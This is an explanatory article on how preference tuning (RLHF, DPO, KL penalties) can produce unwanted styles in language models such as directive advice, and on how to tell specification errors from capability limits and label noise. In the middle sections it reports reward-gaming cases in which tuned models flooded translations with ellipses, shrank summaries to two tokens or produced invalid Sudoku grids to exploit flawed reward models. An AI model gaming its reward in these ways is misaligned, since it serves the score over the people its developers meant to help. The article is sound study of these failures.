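# Does a misspecified objective in preference tuning cause unwanted style in language models?

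## How preference tuning shapes a model's style

A large language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and drawing from those probabilities. Developers first train it on a vast body of text, after which it can continue any document but makes a poor assistant. Later, in preference tuning, they train it further on judgements of which of two or more replies is better. Tuned models often write long replies, flatter the user, sound too sure, give orders and repeat odd words. These are habits of style, meaning how a reply is put rather than whether its content is correct. One possible cause is a specification error, a gap between what the training objective rewards and what the developer meant it to reward. The model may also be incapable of anything better, or the judgements may contain random mistakes.

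### From one judgement to a changed model

In an example preference pair, a user writes that work makes them miserable and asks whether to quit. One reply tells them to quit and gives three reasons. The other asks what matters most to them in a job and what they would live on in the meantime. The rater picks the first reply, which is directive, meaning that it tells the user what to do where questions, options or reflection might serve better. The label records the choice but not the reason for it. The rater may have liked the reply's firmness, its reasons, or just getting an answer.

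Labels like this are used to train a model that already has a style. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early preference-tuned model. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and the resulting model usually serves as the reference model, the model as it stood before preference tuning. If the contractors write bossy answers, the reference model will be bossy before anyone compares two replies. The contractors then ranked four to nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

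Developers generally give raters detailed instructions on which styles and values to favour (Lambert and Calandra, 2023, *The Alignment Ceiling*), so a style may reach the labels because developers asked for it rather than because raters liked it. The rater can also be a second language model, called an LLM judge, which receives the prompt, the replies and a rubric and outputs a choice or a score. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) lists several biases that earlier work found in LLM judges: they favour one answer position regardless of content, longer answers, their own writing, and text that is easy for them to predict.

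A formula turns the choices into numbers. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that every reply has a score, its reward *r*, and that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a preference rate of 50%, and a reward gap of 1 gives 73%. The formula can also be inverted to find the reward gap from a preference rate. If raters choose A 60% of the time, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405.

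The reward model learns these scores. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and training adjusts it to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Any feature that helps to predict the choices can earn reward, such as firmness if firm replies win more often, whether or not the developer cares about it. Lambert and Calandra put the usual ceiling on the reward model's accuracy at 60 to 75% for comparisons it had not seen, though that figure describes the systems of 2022 and 2023.

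In the last step the language model itself changes. The developer trains it to write replies with a high reward, minus a charge for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

In this expression *x* is the prompt, *y* a reply, π the tuned model and π_ref the reference model. The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the tuned model has moved from the reference model. It takes the ratio of each reply's probability under π to its probability under π_ref, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the tuned model's replies. The
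penalty is weighted by β, and a smaller β lets the tuned model move further. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on replies of a certain kind, and its scores become unreliable for replies that are very different.

Two common algorithms for this step are PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization). PPO raises the reward through many small updates to the model. GRPO samples several replies to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

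Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can rearrange the objective above so that the language model supplies the reward itself, as β times the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's tuned and reference probabilities. Putting that quantity into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that a developer can minimize directly on the pairs:

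$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The rater chose reply *y_w* and rejected reply *y_l*. Each update raises the probability of *y_w* and lowers that of *y_l*, and the update is strongest for pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly. In the example, "quit" becomes more likely and the question about what matters becomes less likely. The loss has no term for style, although some variants add one for length.

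### How a 60% preference becomes a 98% habit

The objective with the KL penalty has an exact solution, and DPO aims at the same one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A reply's probability after tuning is proportional to its probability under the reference model times the exponential of its reward divided by β, so a small difference in reward can become a large difference in probability. Suppose the reference model answers questions about quitting in a directive style half the time and in a questioning style the other half, and raters choose the directive reply in 60% of pairs. That preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.405. With β at 0.1, the gap divided by β is 4.05, and the exponential of 4.05 is about 58. At the optimum, the directive style is therefore about 58 times as likely as the questioning one, and its share rises from 50%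 to about 98%.

The penalty does not stop this because, at that strength, it is much smaller than the gain in reward. Going from 50% to 98% directive replies adds 0.196 to the average reward and incurs a penalty of 0.061, a net gain of 0.135. A model that stopped at 60%, matching the raters, would net only 0.039.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved the general form of the two-reply case. If a share *p* of raters prefers a reply, its tuned probability is proportional to its reference probability times *p*^(1/β). They report that β is commonly set between 0.01 and 0.1, so tuning raises the raters' preferences to between the 10th and the 100th power. Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) used a higher value, 0.5, in *Rolling With Resistance*, a study of counselling replies. The shares below, calculated with the same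 formula and again starting from an even split, vary a good deal with β.

| Raters who prefer the directive reply | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Without a KL penalty, tuning gives all the probability to the reply most raters prefer, even if the majority is only 51%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) open with this case in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* to show why the objective needs a second term. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference tuning that uses a reward model.) They then argue that the KL penalty introduces its own distortion, because it pulls the tuned model towards replies that were already likely under the reference model. In the extreme case, which they call preference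 collapse, the reference model gives one of two replies nearly all the probability, and the tuned model does the same whatever the raters prefer. They stress that this bias persists even when the reward model reproduces human preferences perfectly. Better labels would not fix the sharpening in the worked example either, since every label there is sincere and raters chose the questioning reply 40% of the time, yet users get it about 2% of the time.

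That is a specification error if the developer wanted a mixture of replies, or wanted the model to notice which users need to be asked a question, but not if the developer wanted every user to receive the reply that most raters prefer. Where it is an error, the cause lies in the form of the objective as much as in the raters' taste. Slocum and colleagues add that overweighting the majority can even help when raters disagree only because some of them made mistakes.

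Real training only partly meets the assumptions behind this calculation. The calculation assumes that reward depends only on style, but real replies also differ in content, and directive replies may win 60% of comparisons because they happen to contain more useful facts. It also assumes that training reaches the optimum, but developers often stop early. The result depends on the reference model too. The same preference leads to 87% directive replies if the reference model is directive 10% of the time, and to 37% if it is directive 1% of the time. A style the reference model never produces stays at zero however much the raters like it. β is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing β by it, so two laboratories that both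 report a β of 0.1 may be applying quite different optimization pressure.

Some evidence suggests that preference tuning narrows a model's output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a second-hand report of an analysis by Liu, in which supervised fine-tuning preserved the variety of a model's answers and DPO reduced it. The paper adds that, after tuning, between 40 and 79% of the questions in a test of truthfulness drew answers that all meant the same thing. Slocum and colleagues changed the objective itself. They split the KL penalty into two terms, so that a developer can set the reward for variety separately from the pull towards the reference model. After DPO, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters had kept giving the doctor in its short stories the same name, but it produced more varied stories under the new objective. Sampling more randomly from the DPO model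 also increased variety, but it produced strings of non-words. Slocum and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence than the before-and-after comparison because it kept the preference data the same and changed only the objective.

Still, the 98% figure reflects a mathematical tendency and is not a forecast for any given model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings, such as a weak penalty, tend to define a target with a single peak. Training moves models toward that target, but where they end up varies. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cautions that, depending on the model and the data, output can even be more diverse than the text it is meant to match.

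### Best-of-N: seeing what a reward model favours

A researcher can use best-of-N sampling to find out which styles a reward model favours without tuning anything. The researcher samples N replies to a prompt from the untuned model, scores them all with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. In the example, the two styles are equally common and the directive one always scores higher, so the winner is directive unless all N replies are questions. The winner is therefore directive 75% of the time with two samples, 94% with four and 98% with six.

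Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores. In this simplified case, a preference of 51% and one of 90% would give identical results, so the method shows the direction of a reward model's preference better than its strength. Best-of-N also shifts the output distribution only a limited distance from the reference model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the KL divergence as log N − (N − 1)/N, or 0.64 for four samples and 1.84 for sixteen.

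Optimizing harder against a reward model does not always improve results, because the reward model only approximates the judgement the developer cares about. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared the score being optimized with the score from a "gold" reward model, which represented the true standard. Past some point the gold score fell, under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, and a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that performance grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities: the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the training data, and the distance the model may move from its reference. Once the number of comparisons is the limit, letting the model move further improves performance little.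 The extra movement may well go towards whatever the reward model overvalues, and it can easily overvalue a style of writing.

### Unwanted by whose standard?

A style is unwanted only if someone doesn't want it, and the case of the person asking about the job shows that this someone could be any of several people.

A specification error is a gap between the developer's stated intent and the training objective, so identifying one requires knowing that intent, which can be hard to determine. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that was helpful, honest and harmless. During training they put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations they had the contractors put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". A style could therefore rate well under the training instructions and poorly under the evaluation instructions without any rater making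 a mistake. A developer may also borrow a standard from a profession. In motivational interviewing, the counselling method that Chen and colleagues study, giving directive advice without the client's permission is a fault, even if the advice is sensible.

Preference data reflects the rater's standard rather than the user's. Someone rating answers to the quitting question has no job at stake, knows nothing of the user's savings or temper, and compares two texts before going on to the next pair. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their labellers, who had not written the prompts, could misread what the prompt writers intended.

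A user who asks whether to leave a job may be delighted to read "quit", but months later may be either grateful or sorry that nothing made them think about the rent first. A rater who labels the answer on first reading cannot record this later judgement, which may conflict with the user's first reaction. If the developer meant to serve the user's considered judgement, a habit of telling users what to do can be a specification error even if raters and users both like it. If the developer wanted decisive answers and the user comes to regret one, the style is unwanted by that user, but the objective rewarded what the developer intended.

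## Telling a specification error from a capability limit or label noise

Suppose a developer has decided whose standard counts and has written down that the model should ask about people's circumstances before advising them to leave a job. After tuning, the model tells people to quit without asking first. The objective may have rewarded this, the model may be unable to ask a useful question, or random labeling mistakes may have pushed it towards giving orders. Each fault needs a different fix, because a better objective will not help a model that cannot ask good questions, and a more capable model trained on the old objective may still give orders, only more fluently.

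### What each cause predicts

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) defines misspecification as the gap between what a designer intended and what they implemented. This definition covers every part of building the model, so a model that picked up rudeness from its pretraining text would also be misspecified. A specification error in preference tuning is narrower and concerns only what the tuning objective rewards. If such an error causes the directive habit, "quit" earns more reward than a question does. In that case, collecting more labels in the same way will not close the gap, optimizing harder will make the habit more common, and correcting the objective should make it rarer.

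A capability limit means that the model cannot produce the wanted behaviour, however it is prompted or rewarded. For example, it might ask a stock question ("Have you thought this through?") but never one that depends on what the user has just written. No prompt produces the better question, and it doesn't appear in hundreds of samples, so tuning has nothing to reinforce. A more capable model should do better, but when the problem is a specification error, it can do worse. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) cites work on traffic control and other non-language tasks in which more capable agents exploited a faulty reward better and ended up further from the real goal.

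Label noise is random error in preference labels that does not depend on the style of the replies, such as when a rater misreads a sentence or clicks the wrong button. Noise can still give a model a stylistic habit, but only if the errors in a batch of labels happen to favor that style. The habit should shrink as the batch grows, and the errors in a fresh batch are as likely to discourage it as to encourage it.

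Statistical learning theory draws similar lines. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use a standard formula that splits a trained model's shortfall into parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat f) - \mathcal{L}(f^*) = \underbrace{\mathcal{L}(\hat f) - \mathcal{L}(f_{\mathrm{data}})}_{\text{optimization error}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}(f_{\mathrm{data}}) - \mathcal{L}(f_{\mathrm{class}})}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}(f_{\mathrm{class}}) - \mathcal{L}(f^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}$$

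Here 𝓛 is the loss over all the situations the model will meet, *f** is the best conceivable model, *f*_class is the best model the chosen architecture can represent, *f*_data is the best fit to the training data, and *f̂* is the model that training produced. Approximation error corresponds most closely to a capability limit. Estimation error comes from limited or unrepresentative data, and noisy labels add to it. Optimization error arises because training stops short of the best fit. The formula measures all three against the stated objective, so they would remain even if the objective were perfect, and misspecification adds further error. Maier and colleagues argue that every real system has some of each. Explaining a given habit therefore requires asking how much each contributed.

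### Where a specification error can enter

Even when the developer asks raters which reply would help, raters may pick the directive one because it reads quickly or sounds expert. Pang and colleagues imagine a model trained to negotiate, with annotators who carelessly mark every long paragraph as effective. Long paragraphs then earn a high reward even when they make no sense.

A reward model trained on sound judgements can also reward the wrong thing. Pang and colleagues trained a Chinese-to-English translation model on a learned score that estimated, for each token, whether expert annotators would find an error there. The experts had marked 98.3% of the ellipses in the data as free of error, so the scorer gave an ellipsis close to the maximum reward. As training went on, more than three-quarters of the sampled translations came to contain one, even though nobody had preferred ellipses and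 the KL penalty applied throughout. The translations did not improve, and their score for overlap with human reference translations never rose above 21.0, compared with 23.1 for a model trained only by imitation.

A reward model is even less reliable where it has no labels. The same researchers trained a summarizer on a classifier's estimate of whether a summary was faithful to the source articles. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data was seven tokens long. After tuning, more than 90% of the summarizer's outputs had two tokens or fewer. Summaries that short can hardly contradict the source, but no annotator had approved any of that length.

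Even with a perfect reward model, the form of the loss can favour a style. One example is the sharpening that turned a 60% preference into a 98% habit, and another is the KL penalty's pull towards styles already common in the reference model. The DPO loss has no explicit length term, but length still affects it because a reply's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. A developer can look for such effects by balancing the labels so that directive and questioning replies win equally often. If one style still becomes more common, the cause is not a majority for that style in the labels.

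The objective can also miss part of a reply's value when that value appears only later in the conversation. Ordinary preference tuning rewards one complete reply, and Lambert and Calandra point out that no further action follows for that prompt. Suppose raters give "quit" 7 out of 10 and the question 5. Two turns later, the user would rate the advice 9 in the conversation that opened with the question and 6 in the one that opened with "quit". The labels are accurate, but the developer collected them too early. The objective therefore favours "quit" by two points, although the question is ahead by three by the end of the conversation.

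Finally, a single score has to represent raters who disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not given to the reward model, such as who the rater was or which instructions they had. Its example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so tuning teaches the chatbot to say less about them. This is slightly more convenient for richer students, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

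In the quitting example, suppose 60% of raters find the directive reply better by 1 point and 40% find it worse by 3 points. The reply is worse by 0.6 points on average, yet it wins 60% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training on mixed data like this ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average probability of beating the others. The ranking therefore doesn't reflect how strongly raters feel. They also prove that no method using only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit, even with unlimited labels. A developer who wants to account for strength of preference therefore has to collect something other than comparisons.

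One proposed detector is a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each reply. Those ranges yield *r*², the share of the variation in scores that the text accounts for. On data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, one version of the detector gave an *r*² of 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone, and 0.53 for the two combined. A low value suggests that something unrecorded, called hidden context, affects the labels, but it does not identify what. Hidden context includes random mistakes, so a low *r*² alone cannot distinguish disagreement from noise.

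### What random mistakes do to a style

Take the raters who choose the directive reply in 60% of pairs, and flip 20% of their labels at random. The directive reply now wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56% of the time. The reward gap falls from 0.405 to 0.241. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that uses both styles equally, the directive style still reaches about 92%, compared with 98% without the flips. For any true preference rate *p* and any share ε of flipped labels, the observed rate *p′* satisfies

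$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Random flips therefore shrink a majority's lead but cannot reverse it unless they affect more than half of the labels. Even if 40% of labels are wrong, the directive reply wins 52% of comparisons, which at the same β gives 69% directive replies. Noise alone is a poor explanation for a strong habit because it weakens the original preference.

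Siththaranjan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about errors in raters' estimates of a reply's value. If the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply, then under mild further conditions the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. That guarantee may not apply to the quitting example. A rater can understand an instruction immediately but has to guess where a question would lead, so the errors for the two styles may follow different distributions.

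If raters have no preference between the styles, random mistakes create none on average, but a finite batch of labels seldom splits exactly in half. With 1,000 labels, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so 51.6% could easily favor the directive style by chance. At β = 0.1, that would take the style from 50% to about 65%. Another batch could as easily come out at 48.4% and reduce it to 35%. With 10,000 labels, a deviation of one standard error would raise it only to 55%. Only pairs that set one style against the other count toward these totals, and they may be a small part of a large dataset.

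*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies, in theory and in experiments, labels that flip with a fixed probability and labels that become less certain as two replies get closer in quality. Its theorem shows that when a model's internal representations of good and bad examples lie far apart and there are enough samples, the error rate stays near zero until the share of flipped labels, ε, gets close to one half. When the examples overlap, the number of labels needed for the same robustness grows at least roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². This factor is 1 with clean labels, 2.8 at 20% noise and 25 at 40%.

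They then tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, on sets of statements that express or reject a given trait, using DPO and two related losses. They flipped 0 to 50% of the labels in five-point steps and averaged ten runs at each step. For a trait whose two sides the model represented very differently, accuracy held up at noise rates where accuracy for a less separated trait had already begun a nearly linear decline. Im and Li measured whether the tuned model ranked unseen pairs correctly and did not examine how it wrote. Their results support the view that moderate noise leaves a clear preference intact, but they don't show how often a chance bias in the labels becomes a visible habit in the model's writing.

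### Mistakes that lean one way

Rater mistakes that favor one style act as a specification error, even though nobody intended the pattern. Suppose raters have no real preference, but hurry through a tenth of comparisons and choose the directive reply without reading the other one. The directive reply then wins 55% of the time, and tuning at β = 0.1 raises its share from 50% to 88%. Another million labels from the same raters would only make the 55% estimate more precise.

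Pang and colleagues demonstrated the effect of mislabelled data using Sudoku grids instead of prose. They trained a classifier on a million grids labelled valid or invalid. The only errors were 500 invalid grids (0.05%) labelled valid, and these were the only grids that ended in 7. The classifier was right on 99.3% of held-out grids, but it also accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tried. They then used its output as the reward for training a small model to complete partly filled grids. After training, about 85% of the model's completions ended in 7, and fewer than 15% were valid. A model trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the 500 mislabelled ones, got 74.7% right.

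The paper calls this a noise-induced spurious correlation and distinguishes it from naturally occurring ones such as the ellipses, where the labels were accurate. Every error carried the same mark, so this "noise" is not label noise in the sense of random mistakes. If the 500 errors had been spread across grids with many different endings, the classifier would have had no such pattern to learn. The experiment also shows that a reward model's overall accuracy reveals little.

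The condition of the raters is a more speculative source of one-sided error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained strain, for instance after hours of distressing material, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If a share *f* of labels comes from raters in that state, and their preference shifts by δ, the overall preference shifts by *f*δ. The paper uses illustrative values, neither of them measured, of 20% for *f* and 15 points for δ. These would turn an even split into 53% to 47%, which at β = 0.1 would give the favoured style a share of 77%.

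Shared working conditions would also make chance leans larger. In another of their illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and give one label each, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements in the same group. A standard correction for grouped data divides the number of labels by 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9, leaving the equivalent of about 48 independent labels. The standard error rises from 1.6 points to 7.2. A lean of that size would take one style to about 95% even if raters had no underlying preference, and more labels from the same few groups would do little to correct it.

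Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to test whether raters' state affects their preference labels. With timestamps and rater identities, a developer could check whether preferences drift during a session, rise with exposure to distressing prompts, or shift together across raters when a vendor changes its policies. If the labels stay stable after accounting for topic, model version and rubric changes, the hypothesis loses support. Outsiders rarely have such records, so the planned pilot examines model output instead. It would give 200 prompts, a quarter of them neutral, to three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, and measure features such as how early each reply validates the user's feelings. They had not run the pilot when they published the plan in September 2026, and they say that even a positive result would not link the style to the raters' state.

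### Habits that came from elsewhere

A validating style could have entered Tulu during fine-tuning or preference tuning, because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote some of the replies Tulu learned to imitate and later judged pairs for its preference tuning. A habit inherited from pretraining or fine-tuning should already be visible in the reference model. If preference tuning then strengthens the habit, inheritance explains its origin but not the increase.

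A style can also spread from one kind of prompt to another. A developer may rightly reward short, firm instructions for people repairing a printer and then find the same firmness in replies about a marriage. Kenton and colleagues count behaviour in unforeseen situations as a form of misspecification, because the designer has not properly specified what should happen there. On the narrower definition, the objective was wrong if tuning included prompts about marriages and the reward model scored firmness highly on them. If tuning included only printer prompts, the objective did not score replies about marriages, and the firmness carried over through generalization. The developer can test for this carryover by retraining without the printer prompts and checking whether the advice about marriages becomes less firm.

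The habit a model learns can also vary between training runs. When Pang and colleagues repeated their translation experiment, one run overused the word "conduct", putting it in sentences where it made no sense, and another overused the phrase "in accordance with". Annotators had marked about 95% of the uses of "conduct" as error-free, so the data contained more than one pattern to exploit. A developer who collects fresh labels and sees the habit change direction should therefore first repeat the training on the old labels with different random seeds. If the habit changes there too, the fresh labels may not have caused the change.

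In a deployed chatbot, the unwanted style may simply come from the system prompt, the text an operator places before every conversation. An instruction such as "Be decisive and concise" would be enough to cause it. The audit of raters' state therefore includes a run without a system prompt, but someone testing a commercial product from outside may be unable to remove the prompt.

### Which tests separate the causes

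The easiest test is to ask the model for the missing behaviour, for example with "Find out what you need to know before you advise me". If the model then asks good questions, a capability limit isn't the cause, at least for the prompts tried. Its habit of not asking might still come from the reward, noisy labels, imitation or the system prompt.

A related check compares what a model writes with what it chooses. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, did this with eight models on summaries, advice and questions about documents. They had each model write replies meant to deserve scores from 1 to 5, and recorded which features, such as length or fluency, increased with the score. They also had the models choose between existing replies. The highest correlation between a model's ranking of the features and the human ranking was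 0.822 for judging and 0.289 for writing. A model that can pick out the better reply has learned what makes it better, though it may still lack the skill to write that way. Giving the writers feedback from model judges also brought their replies closer to human preferences, so at least part of the gap was not a fixed limit.

The remaining tests require access to the training data, the reward model or the intermediate versions of the language model. In a paired-rewrite test, for example, the reward model scores two versions of a reply that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one stylistic feature.

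| Test | If a specification error is the cause | If a capability limit is the cause | If label noise is the cause | What the test cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the behaviour by prompt | The model usually manages it | The model fails however one asks | The model usually manages it | Why the model does not do it unprompted; a failure may only mean a poor prompt |
| Compare the model before and after tuning | The unwanted style grows | The wanted style is missing from both versions | The unwanted style may grow by chance | Whether the objective or the new training data caused the change |
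| Relabel the same pairs with fresh raters | The same lean returns, if it came from the raters | No particular result | The lean disappears or reverses | A bias that both groups of raters share, or an error that enters after labelling |
| Score paired rewrites | The reward model consistently favours the unwanted style | The reward model may already favour the wanted style | The preference changes between reward models trained on fresh labels | Whether raters share the preference, or whether tuning acts on it |
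| Raise optimization pressure | The unwanted style becomes more common | The wanted style still does not appear | A chance lean also becomes stronger | Whether the lean is systematic or accidental |
| Change only the objective and retrain | The unwanted style declines | The wanted style still does not appear | The effect varies with the batch of labels | Whether the same cause operates in other models |

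Each entry in the table is for a habit with a single cause, but a real habit can have more than one. A model may ask poor questions and also earn less reward for asking any. Correcting the reward would then make the model ask more questions, but not good ones, and a developer who looked only at the quality of the advice might wrongly conclude that the reward had played no part.

Sample size limits what relabelling can establish. If fresh raters choose the directive reply in 60% of 1,000 pairs, the result is more than six standard errors from an even split, and chance is no longer a serious explanation. A lean of 51.6% needs about 3,900 labels to be even two standard errors from 50%. The new raters should also come from a different vendor and work under different conditions. If the original raters were tired or badly instructed, colleagues in the same position may repeat their errors, and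 the agreement would look like independent confirmation.

Retraining with only the objective changed is the strongest of these tests, because it intervenes on the suspected cause. The comparison should keep the prompts, the starting model and the amount of training the same, and use several random seeds for each objective. Raising β makes almost any habit that tuning introduced less common, so a decline after that change is weak evidence about which part of the reward was at fault. Removing only the reward for firmness is more informative. If orders to quit then fall back to the reference model's rate and nothing else about the replies changes much, the reward for firmness caused the increase.

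### If the raters really want the style

Suppose all the tests indicate that the style comes from the raters, and the raters confirm that they like being told what to do. One might then argue that the objective worked as it should and the developer was wrong about what people want, so it would be a mistake to blame the training and call this a specification error.

Kenton and colleagues' definition leads to the opposite conclusion, because it compares the result with what the designer intended, whether or not the intention was wise. They also note that "what a human wants" can mean several things, including a person's instructions, the preferences their choices reveal, the preferences they would have if better informed, and their wellbeing. A preference label records only a choice, so sincere labels can still miss the target if the developer was aiming for informed preferences or wellbeing.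 If the developer was aiming for the choices themselves, there is much less to object to when raters are sincere, although tuning may still have exaggerated the majority's preference.

If we define a specification error by what the developer intended, a developer who dislikes a habit can always claim afterwards to have intended something else, and every unpopular style then becomes a specification error. The claim needs evidence from before the results came in, such as the instructions given to raters or a published description of how the model should behave. If those instructions asked for decisive answers, a developer who later objects to decisiveness has changed their mind rather than found a specification error.

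## Directive advice in counselling and personal conversations

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method for people who are unsure about making a change, such as drinking less or giving up smoking. Its practitioners had a written standard for advice before anyone used that standard to evaluate a chatbot. When a client says that everyone at university drinks, counsellors call this "sustain talk", an argument for carrying on as before. The counsellor should then "roll with the resistance" by reflecting the client's position accurately, leaving the decision to the client, and keeping open the change the client came in to consider.

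In motivational interviewing, a counsellor tries to draw the motivation for change out of the client. The counsellor can fail by capitulating to keep the client comfortable, for example by dropping the subject or agreeing that the client's drinking is fine. The opposite failure is confrontation, which includes arguing, warning, moralising and giving directive advice without permission. *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) explains that confrontation and unsolicited advice may trigger resistance. The same advice can be acceptable once the client has agreed to hear it.

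### Earlier studies of model therapists

*A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 as therapists, using a language model to label the techniques in their replies. All four offered solutions more often than human therapists did on average, by 31.9 percentage points for GPT-4, 23.1 for GPT-3.5, 19.9 for the larger Llama 2 and 8.5 for the smaller one. They also did so more often than human therapists in sessions that experts had rated as poor. However, the models reflected more on clients' needs and strengths than the therapists in those poor sessions did.

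In both pairs, the more capable model had the stronger habit, which is the opposite of what we would expect if limited capability were the cause. However, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also differ in many other ways. Chiu and colleagues suggested that RLHF was a plausible cause, because it trains models to solve users' tasks and give advice. They did not test this, since they compared the models with human therapists rather than with the same models before preference tuning.

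Huang and colleagues found that a prompt written for motivational interviewing reduced GPT-4's inappropriate advice by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also rated GPT-4 above the human therapists at managing advice. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, but the two teams counted different things, and a therapist can offer many solutions while still waiting for the client to ask for them.

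### Changing only the rejected replies

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues came closer to testing causation by changing what the training penalised and observing the effect on style. They took 452 points from AnnoMI, a collection of 133 expert-labelled transcripts of demonstration counselling sessions. At each point, a client had just argued against changing, and models wrote the counsellor's next reply. The researchers trained on 298 of these points and tested on 142 others that covered none of the same topics.

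They scored replies from 0 to 3 on two scales. Goal persistence is 0 if the reply abandons the change and 3 if it keeps the change under discussion and raises a concrete next step. Relational attunement is 0 if the reply argues, warns or directs without permission, and 3 if it reflects the feeling behind the client's words and respects their freedom to choose. A reply that rolls with resistance scores at least 2 on both. A confrontational reply scores high on persistence but low on attunement, and a capitulating reply does the reverse.

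The study used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which their developers had already tuned. Before further training, the models seldom capitulated but often confronted the client.

| Model | Rolled with resistance | Confronted | Capitulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 35% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 60% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 24% | 7% |

The remaining replies scored low on both scales. These shares come from fairly random sampling, which makes failures more likely. When Qwen3 always output its most probable next token, 85% of its replies on the test set rolled with resistance.

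Chen and colleagues built sets of preference pairs that shared a pool of good replies but differed in the kind of failure in the rejected reply. For Qwen3, one set had 527 pairs in which the rejected reply was confrontational, and another had 499 in which it was capitulating. They kept the two replies in each pair within 15% of each other in length, so that the model could not simply learn to write longer or shorter replies. They trained with DPO at β = 0.5. One family of models wrote the synthetic replies, another labelled them, and a third judged the results, so no model graded writing from its own family.

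The judge compared a reply from the trained model with one from the original model, without being told which was which. It picked the reply that better kept the session focused on its goal and, separately, the one that better respected the client's autonomy. A win rate of 0.50 means the trained model did as well as the original.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Attunement | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.50 |
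| Original model with an added instruction | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Trained to imitate the good replies | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| DPO, rejecting capitulation | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| DPO, rejecting both equally | 0.58 | 0.42 |
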